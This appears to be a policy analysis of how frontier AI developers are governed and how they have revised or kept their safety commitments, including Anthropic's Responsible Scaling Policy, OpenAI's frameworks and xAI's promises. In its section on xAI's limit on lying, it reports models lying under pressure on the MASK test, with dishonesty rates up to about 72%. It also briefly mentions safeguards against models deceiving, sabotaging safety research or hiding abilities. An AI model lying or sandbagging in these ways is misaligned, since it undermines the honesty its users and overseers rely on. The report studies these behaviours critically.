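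Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published a prospectus in Hong Kong in December 2025 and listed the following month. The prospectus reports a 2024 loss of almost 3 billion yuan on revenue of about 312 million yuan, and identifies the largest shareholders. It is the fullest record of any Chinese company whose main business is building frontier models. Z.ai had promised a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but by June 2026 it had published only what the stock exchange required.

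In China, a government agency can stop a release. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. The agency publishes a list of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders can confirm only that a product passed. Registration mostly concerns content, and it doesn't obviously prevent a company from posting a model's weights online for people in other countries. Mistral and all three Chinese developers have posted model weights online. Once weights are public, outsiders can test the model without permission, but no board or regulator can recall it.

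### Does the legal structure make any difference?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined the governance of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a report that the AI Now Institute, a research group, published on November 19, 2026. The three are natural to compare because they state almost the same mission but have different legal forms. Google DeepMind is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI is a former nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. The report describes each company's structure and how it changed, then compares that structure with what the company did.

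Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. The explanation is that AI costs so much that every lab has to satisfy investors, regardless of its charter. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite revenue of $33.2 billion. DeepMind's failure to win independence and OpenAI's removal of its profit caps both fit this account well.

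"Any" tension is a strong claim, though, and two episodes at OpenAI count against it. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. And in 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after two attorneys general intervened, which they could do only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. The second case suggests that a structure can matter a great deal when it gives an outsider the power to enforce it. That is compatible with the more careful wording in the report's abstract, that structure *alone* does not hold companies to their missions (Lévesque 2026, in *Coming Soon*).

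Motives are also hard to infer from conduct. Anthropic would argue that it needs revenue to stay at the frontier and that staying there serves its mission. A decision to release a profitable model fits both that account and Lévesque's. Only decisions that cost a company a lot of money could distinguish the two accounts, and the public may never find out when a company quietly holds a model back. So the public record probably contains too few of the cases that would count against the finding. Because the three companies are under similar financial pressure, it is also hard to tell whether Anthropic would have behaved worse as an ordinary corporation.

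Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the missions further, but also to give activists new tools through shareholder campaigns and securities law. The weakening was still a forecast when the report came out, on Anthropic's first day of trading. Whether activists gain useful tools depends heavily on where a company incorporates. An activist with a modest amount of Anthropic stock could sue its directors over the mission, while one with a similar holding in SpaceX could do little beyond reading its filings.

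The table below adds OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the safety committee can step in. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say. "Unknown" means no public document reliably identifies such a body.

| Developer | Owner | Legal form | Voting control | Who can stop a release | Best source |
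|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its Foundation, Microsoft, other investors, staff | Delaware public benefit corporation | Foundation appoints the directors | Chief executive; the Foundation's safety committee | Certificate of incorporation; agreements with attorneys general |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, Amazon, Google, the public | Listed Delaware public benefit corporation | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders have 50.1% on most other matters | Management or the board; final say unclear | Final prospectus, November 2026 |
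| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Division of a listed corporation, partly in a UK company | Page and Brin, just over half (early 2025) | Executives; no independent body known | Alphabet's yearly filings; Companies House |
| Meta's AI group | Meta | Division of a listed corporation | Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | An unnamed leadership team (February 2025) | Meta's yearly filings |
| xAI | SpaceX | Limited liability company under a listed Texas corporation | Musk, 82.4% (expected after the June 2026 offering) | Musk, as chief executive; no independent body known | SpaceX's securities filings |
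| Mistral | Founders, ASML, other investors | Private French company | Depends on unpublished agreements | Unknown | French business register; ASML's announcements |
| DeepSeek | Mostly Liang (early 2025) | Private Chinese company | Liang | Company body unknown; regulator, for public services in China | Chinese company register |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Listed Cayman Islands company | Partnership nominates most directors | Company body unknown; regulator, for public services in China | Yearly report to the US regulator |
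| Z.ai | Founders, investment funds, the public | Chinese company listed in Hong Kong | Largest holders named in the prospectus | Company body unknown; regulator, for public services in China | Prospectus, December 2025 |

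## How have the labs rewritten their safety commitments?

Outsiders can track changes to a safety framework more easily than changes in a shareholding, because the company publishes the text and usually numbers the versions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI has issued two versions of its Preparedness Framework, the second in April 2025. The biggest change to either policy came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did.

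### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The levels were based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which begins with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has measures that keep the risks acceptable.

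The promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. A careful reader could have known before 2026 that the promise depended partly on competitors, but most people understood it as unconditional.

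Anthropic also loosened some details before the big rewrite. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after recently missing the three-month deadline by three days. Anthropic argued that rushed tests are worse, and six months may be the better interval. But outsiders had only the company's word that the three-month deadline was the problem.

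Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections. Under the new version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model's weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. It called the revision minor. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post that appeared around the launch, accused the company of repeatedly loosening its commitments in this way.

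### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk low are now mostly in the second group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still the latest version when the company updated its policy page on December 2, puts it bluntly: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What remains of the promise to pause depends on the competition:

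| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | The same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
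| At least one such competitor has weak safeguards | The same, unless Anthropic used the footnote | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most because one careless competitor is enough to put Anthropic in that situation. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because others are doing the same, it must explain its reasoning in a public Risk Report, which both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This gives the trust a formal vote on some individual decisions, whereas the 2024 version only required the board to consult it about changes to the policy.

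The table also depends on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each triple a model's effective scale in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

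In July 2026 Anthropic clarified this test in a way that makes it harder to meet. If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back up to ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Under version 3.4 this doesn't count, because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, not steady progress. This is reasonable, though it means that AI could be doing most of the research before the remaining promises to delay apply.

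### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains Anthropic's rewrite at length. He is well informed but hardly neutral. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He mostly defends the change as a fix for a bad design, and says that neither a rise in risk nor a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted it.

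Karnofsky first argues that the higher safety levels were out of reach. Most people took them to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it so soon without pausing development, possibly for years. Because nobody could meet this goal, it did little to motivate staff. By contrast, making it hard to extract weapons advice from Claude was ambitious but achievable, and he believes the company did much better on it because of the RSP.

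Karnofsky also thinks the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a ruinous pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

The third argument is that a company that paused while the risk was still unclear would appear to be raising a false alarm, and some of its competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping someone build a weapon was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in this uncertain position.

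### The critics' answer

Critics accept much of this account but draw the opposite conclusion. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher argues that the pressure Karnofsky describes is a reason to stop letting companies judge themselves. On this view, the old requirements were sound but failed because they applied only to Anthropic. Gallagher would have outside experts write the standards under government supervision, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules. The article also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

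Karnofsky half agrees with that prediction. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and would rather companies admitted it early. His argument is a good explanation of why the promise was unlikely to survive but a weaker defense of its replacement, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, still make the final decision on most Risk Reports. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version.

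On November 30, 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

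So a company can drop a promise to pause and still pause. But the delay doesn't appear to rest on the RSP. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary steps as ones "we hope to formalize over time", and Anthropic had not added them to the policy by December 2. If it shortened the 14 days to seven, it would not have to record the change in the policy's change log. (One lead needs following up. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP shortly before its listing. Which part it was could change how one reads the delay.)

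### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, labeled a beta, in December 2023. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI cut the main list of dangers to three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It left persuasion to its other policies and reduced the four risk levels to two. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them even during development.

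Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI thus moved toward the position Anthropic adopted ten months later, but its change drew much less attention.

OpenAI reportedly left another change off its list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the 2023 version promised tests on fine-tuned models, meaning copies given extra training for a particular misuse. These tests matter because a model that seems harmless in ordinary use may become much better at biology, for example, after a little specialized training. By Adler's reading, version 2 requires them only if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. Anyone can check this by comparing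 the two versions, but someone who read only OpenAI's list wouldn't know to do so.

OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026, it had gone 17 months without an update and didn't reflect the company's new structure, as Not For Private Gain complained. The framework also lacked the safeguards for Critical models that OpenAI had planned to add before any model reached that level.

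On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new framework was coming and that the new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the first at that level.

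OpenAI has since explained its rules in a series of posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, gives early guidelines for a training run's safety documentation and says that a framework to codify them is in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers safeguards from the research stage to public release. These posts may well be stricter than the 2025 Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised version by early December. Outsiders must therefore piece together OpenAI's current commitments from an old policy and several newer posts, and guess which applies where they differ.

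### Google DeepMind, Meta and the rest

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, mostly by adding risks. Version 3.0 has thresholds for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. But Google, too, wrote in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

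Meta's February 2025 framework is narrower. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but barely addresses losing control of a model. The wording is strong within those limits, with Meta writing that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is useful for seeing how typical each promise was in December 2025:

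| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight, inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
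| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The counts don't measure strength, since a weak clause counts as much as a strict one. They also go out of date. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so METR's entry for halting development now needs a note that Anthropic's promise to halt holds only in certain competitive situations.

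### A second set of documents for the law

California's SB 53 could have turned the existing voluntary policies into legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI instead wrote separate documents to satisfy the law.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic wrote this document, not the RSP, to comply with SB 53, so the law didn't prevent the company from dropping its promise to pause less than two months later.

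OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, written for SB 53 and for the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found that several promises had become weaker or disappeared. The treatment of outside testers is a good example:

| Part of the commitment | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (written for the law) |
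|---|---|---|
| Is OpenAI obliged to act? | It "will" work with outsiders, under the conditions below | It "may solicit and obtain input" |
| What do outsiders do? | Test the model's abilities and try to defeat its safeguards | Give input |
| When? | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | When OpenAI chooses |
| Which models does the framework cover? | Released models and those used only inside the company | Mostly released models |

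The difference is real but smaller than the campaigners suggest. OpenAI decides when a release warrants outside testing, so a tester it never invited would struggle to show that the company had broken either document. The campaigners have a stronger case on halting development. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the campaigners found no such requirement in the legal version. They also found nothing in it that assigns decisions about thresholds and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee responsible for them under the voluntary policy.

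Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic points out that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in its own way, and wants to keep the RSP focused on the dangers it considers worst. Also, a company that can be fined for missing a goal will set easier goals, so Anthropic might have removed the ambitious parts of the RSP sooner if it had become legally binding. But keeping them separate means, as Gallagher argues, that an auditor who confirmed that Anthropic had obeyed its Frontier Compliance Framework would have confirmed very little.

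### Bans on military use

Promises about military use are in other documents, usually a company's terms of use or statement of principles, and most of the companies that had bans have relaxed them. OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" applications until January 10, 2024, when the company rewrote the policy without those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said the rewrite made the policy clearer. Two days later, The Intercept revealed the deletion after its reporter compared the versions.

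In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it replaced its AI principles with a version that has no list of forbidden uses. The blog post announcing the new principles argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google didn't draw attention to the list's removal in the post, but journalists noticed it the same day.

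Meta kept the ban on military use in the license terms for its Llama models, but in November 2024 it announced an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors.

Anthropic's terms have allowed some intelligence work for selected government agencies since 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterward. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the agreement.

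### Finding the changes

Announced changes are the easiest to record, but the announcements may be incomplete. In version 2.1 of the RSP (March 2025), Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had built models at the level below. Anthropic recorded this in the change log at the back of the policy, but the summary on the policy's web page lists only the replacement commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The same page has a "redline", a copy with every edit marked, for five of the eight revisions, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of 3.0 would be of little use because Anthropic rewrote nearly everything, but one of 2.1 would have made the dropped commitment obvious.

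Finding unannounced changes requires a copy of the old text. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher sorts its recent findings into companies evading their rules, ignoring them and changing them. The last group includes RSP version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and defended at length, so the categories don't indicate how openly a company acted. Gallagher doesn't explain how the Midas Project notices edits. The usual method is to save each policy at regular intervals, use software to mark differences from the previous copy, and have a person judge whether they matter.

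That method can't detect a change of meaning when the words stay the same. This happened with Meta's military exception and with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which still describes the company as it was before the restructuring. A company can also choose a convenient reading of an ambiguous sentence, as critics say OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without certain safeguards.

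The hardest cases are promises that refer to other documents. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds their own risk thresholds. The wording of that promise has not changed, but it arguably became weaker when Anthropic turned many of its required safeguards into recommendations for the industry. A record of the Seoul text should therefore note which version of each company's framework was in force.

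### When revision is an improvement

A company has a reason to keep bad rules and promise as little as possible if every revision counts against it. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious RSP in 2023 if he had known how people would react to later changes. He asks critics to judge each change on its merits, without assuming it is bad or fine.

By that standard, the 2026 versions of the RSP are mixed. The Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which the public might otherwise know nothing about. In April, the company gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it committed to disclosing each redaction, but it also stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive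 to share widely in a growing company, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

The new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals, is the best test of Karnofsky's claim that achievable targets work better than impossible ones. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that finds ways around Claude's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic did the grading itself, and a target reached that early may have been too easy. But the goal was specific enough for an outside reviewer to check, unlike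 the old requirement to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

In its October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy by January 15, 2027 on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The policy could turn the voluntary delay and the 14-day wait into written rules, with conditions that outsiders could compare with what the company does.

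## How can an outsider tell whether a commitment was kept?

Anthropic's roadmap goals are easy to check because each one has a date and a stated result. Most safety promises are harder to check. It helps to break a promise into five parts: who must act, what triggers the duty, what the company must do, by when, and what public evidence this would leave.

For a simple example, OpenAI promised to have a second director who serves only on its nonprofit board within a year of completing its restructuring. An outsider could check this by looking for an announcement. Paul Christiano's appointment was announced before the deadline, so OpenAI kept this promise.

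An outsider can judge a commitment kept if the evidence shows that the company did what it promised on time, and broken if the commitment clearly applied and the company clearly didn't meet it. If the main facts are public but people interpret the commitment differently, the result is disputed, and someone with the authority to interpret the text has to settle it. If the meaning is clear but the facts are private, an outsider can't determine the result without documents or a witness.

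xAI's statement about its security shows how facts can be missing. In August 2025 the company wrote that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), an AI Lab Watch post, calls this implausible, partly because Elon Musk said the next week that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. But code isn't the same as model weights, and xAI has not published any outside review of its security. The post suggests that xAI could let an auditor look and then comment publicly.

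Evidence can also change after it is published. According to the same post, xAI removed a passage about tests by the UK AI Security Institute from a model card within two days of publishing it, without changing the "last updated" date. Anyone checking a commitment should save a copy of the evidence on the day they find it.

The table applies the five parts to four promises that critics say companies broke. Nobody maintains a comparable list of promises that companies quietly kept, so these cases can't show how often labs keep their promises.

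| | xAI's finished framework | xAI's limit on lying | Google's repeat risk assessment | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | xAI | xAI | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| Trigger | Publication of the draft | Deployment of a system | A later version of a model with important new abilities or much better performance | High cyber capability, perhaps only together with long-range autonomy |
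| Duty | Publish an updated version | Keep the lying rate on the MASK test under 50% | Assess the risks again, unless the old assessment still holds | Put the safeguards in place |
| By when | May 2025 | Deployment | Not stated | Deployment |
| Public trace | The document | The model card | None promised | The safety report |

### xAI's deadline

xAI was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. That month it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), in which it wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The file is dated February 10, and xAI posted another copy dated February 20, so the update was due on May 10 or May 20. The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, about three months late either way.

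xAI doesn't appear to have explained the delay, and it doesn't mention the missed date in the finished document. It could argue that a plan is not a promise. That is fair as far as the word goes, but a company that gives a date invites people to rely on it. "Broken" seems right, with a note that xAI wrote "plan" and not "will".

It is less clear whether xAI met the Seoul deadline. Gallagher counts the finished framework as six months late, which assumes the draft didn't fulfill the Seoul promise. Most of the draft's limits were placeholders, such as "X%" followed by an example, and xAI expected to apply the draft only to models it had not yet started developing. The signatories had promised to set thresholds, so Gallagher's reading seems better. But xAI could reply that it did publish something on time, and there is no sign that the summit's hosts ruled on whether a draft was enough.

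The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before finishing its framework. Fortune (2025) asked the company whether the model had a safety report and got no reply. xAI published one on August 20, the same day as the framework.

### xAI's limit on lying

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask the model about a fact in a situation where lying would help, then ask about it again neutrally and compare the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no to the neutral question, it has lied.

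xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the "dishonesty rate" as the fraction of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. Under the August framework, xAI accepts a system for deployment if this rate is "less than 1 out of 2". Grok 4's rate was 43%, which is below that limit.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the company set this limit, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 for a new programming model, meaning that it gave dishonest answers to more than seven questions in ten. The card describes this rate as higher than Grok 4's, so a higher number clearly means more dishonesty.

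Secondary accounts are less reliable on this point. Gallagher correctly treats 71.9% as a breach, but gives a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The threshold is a maximum lying rate, so the 49% must be a lying rate. The LLM Stats leaderboard *MASK* lists the same model at 51%, apparently after subtracting 49 from 100. A reader who took the 51% for a lying rate would wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded the threshold.

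Subtracting the lying rate from 100% doesn't give an honesty rate either, because a model can also dodge the question or have no settled belief. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 2 lied on 63% of questions, was honest on 14%, and did neither on the other 23%.

xAI defended the release of Grok Code Fast 1 in its model card. It suggested that the high rate might partly come from safety training, which teaches the model to answer everything that isn't clearly a prohibited request. It intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

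These are reasons to worry less about the result, but the limit had no exception for coding models. xAI wrote in the same card that it ran these tests because customers could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as a coding agent does.

xAI had a better defense that it didn't use. At the end of the framework, it wrote that for some kinds of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. A dated record showing that managers had weighed this before the release would weaken the case against the company. But xAI doesn't mention the limit or the exception in the card, and arguing that a result is unimportant is different from arguing that the benefits outweigh it. On the public evidence, xAI broke this promise. The Information reached the same conclusion in *XAI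 Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025).

There may have been a second breach. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists the model's dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. If xAI's limit covers every mode that customers can use, the 63% rate is a breach.

### Google's Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use more computing power on a problem before answering. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This was nearly double the score of an earlier preview of Deep Think, which the ARC Prize Foundation had put at 45.1%. Gallagher compares the new score with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, which is a less fair comparison.

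The rule in force was version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Under it, Google repeats its assessment for a later version of a model if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but doesn't have to repeat the steps if the previous assessment is still appropriate. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which Google DeepMind published for the update, contains results in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming but none on safety.

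A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. According to Gallagher, the spokesperson said when asked again that Google had also run extra safety tests, and that these had shown the model was safe to release.

The first explanation fits Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model. If Google had only let the same model think for longer, a determined user might have gotten some of the same benefit by running the old version many times. But a week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, in which case the first explanation was wrong.

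Google could still call Gemini 3.1 Pro a later version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than a new model. That wouldn't help much, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model "significantly outperforms" its predecessor, which would meet the trigger anyway.

Google also relies on what it calls a safety buffer. It sets alert levels below the point of real danger, so that if one model stays under them, the company can assume that models developed before the next round of tests are safe too. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert level for cyberattacks, so Google couldn't use this argument for that risk.

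A new assessment was therefore very probably due. An outsider cannot determine whether Google did it in time. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below every critical level, although the model almost always solved three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. It dated these results only "February, 2026", so it could have run the tests before or after February 12. The framework also sets no deadline for reassessing a later version, so Google might technically have complied even if it tested a few days after the release. Dated test logs, and confirmation of which model users were getting on February 12, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

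The missing safety report is a separate matter. Google's framework promised at most to share information with governments, and possibly other organizations, when a model posed a serious risk that Google had not dealt with. California's SB 53 may have required more. According to the law firm O'Melveny, developers must publish a report each time they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. Whether this update required a report also depends partly on which model it used.

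### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

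OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model. There it explained that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

The dispute is about whether the trigger has one condition or two. OpenAI's two-condition reading makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking but needs constant human direction has fewer chances to go rogue. But according to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. That weakens its defense considerably, because a company that can't measure autonomy well can't be confident the second condition wasn't met.

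Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, both experienced readers of such policies, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI also explained its reading in the same document that reported on the model, although it could have amended the framework first.

Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the safety report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Fortune notes that SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI could answer that the report did not mislead anyone who read the disclosure on page 29.

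This case is disputed. Drafts and emails from 2025, when OpenAI wrote the framework, could show what the drafters meant. The company's internal evidence on the model's autonomy and a list of the safeguards running on the release date would show whether it met the rule under either reading. Someone with authority would then have to choose between the readings.

No official appears to have ruled on the complaint by early December 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something that "some have claimed". Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI, but that investigation concerns the Hugging Face break-in. The lack of a ruling doesn't mean OpenAI complied. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the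 law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### Precise promises are easier to break

Outsiders could tell that xAI had broken its commitment because the company had committed to a specific number, but they have no way to show that a company has broken a promise only to keep risks "acceptable".

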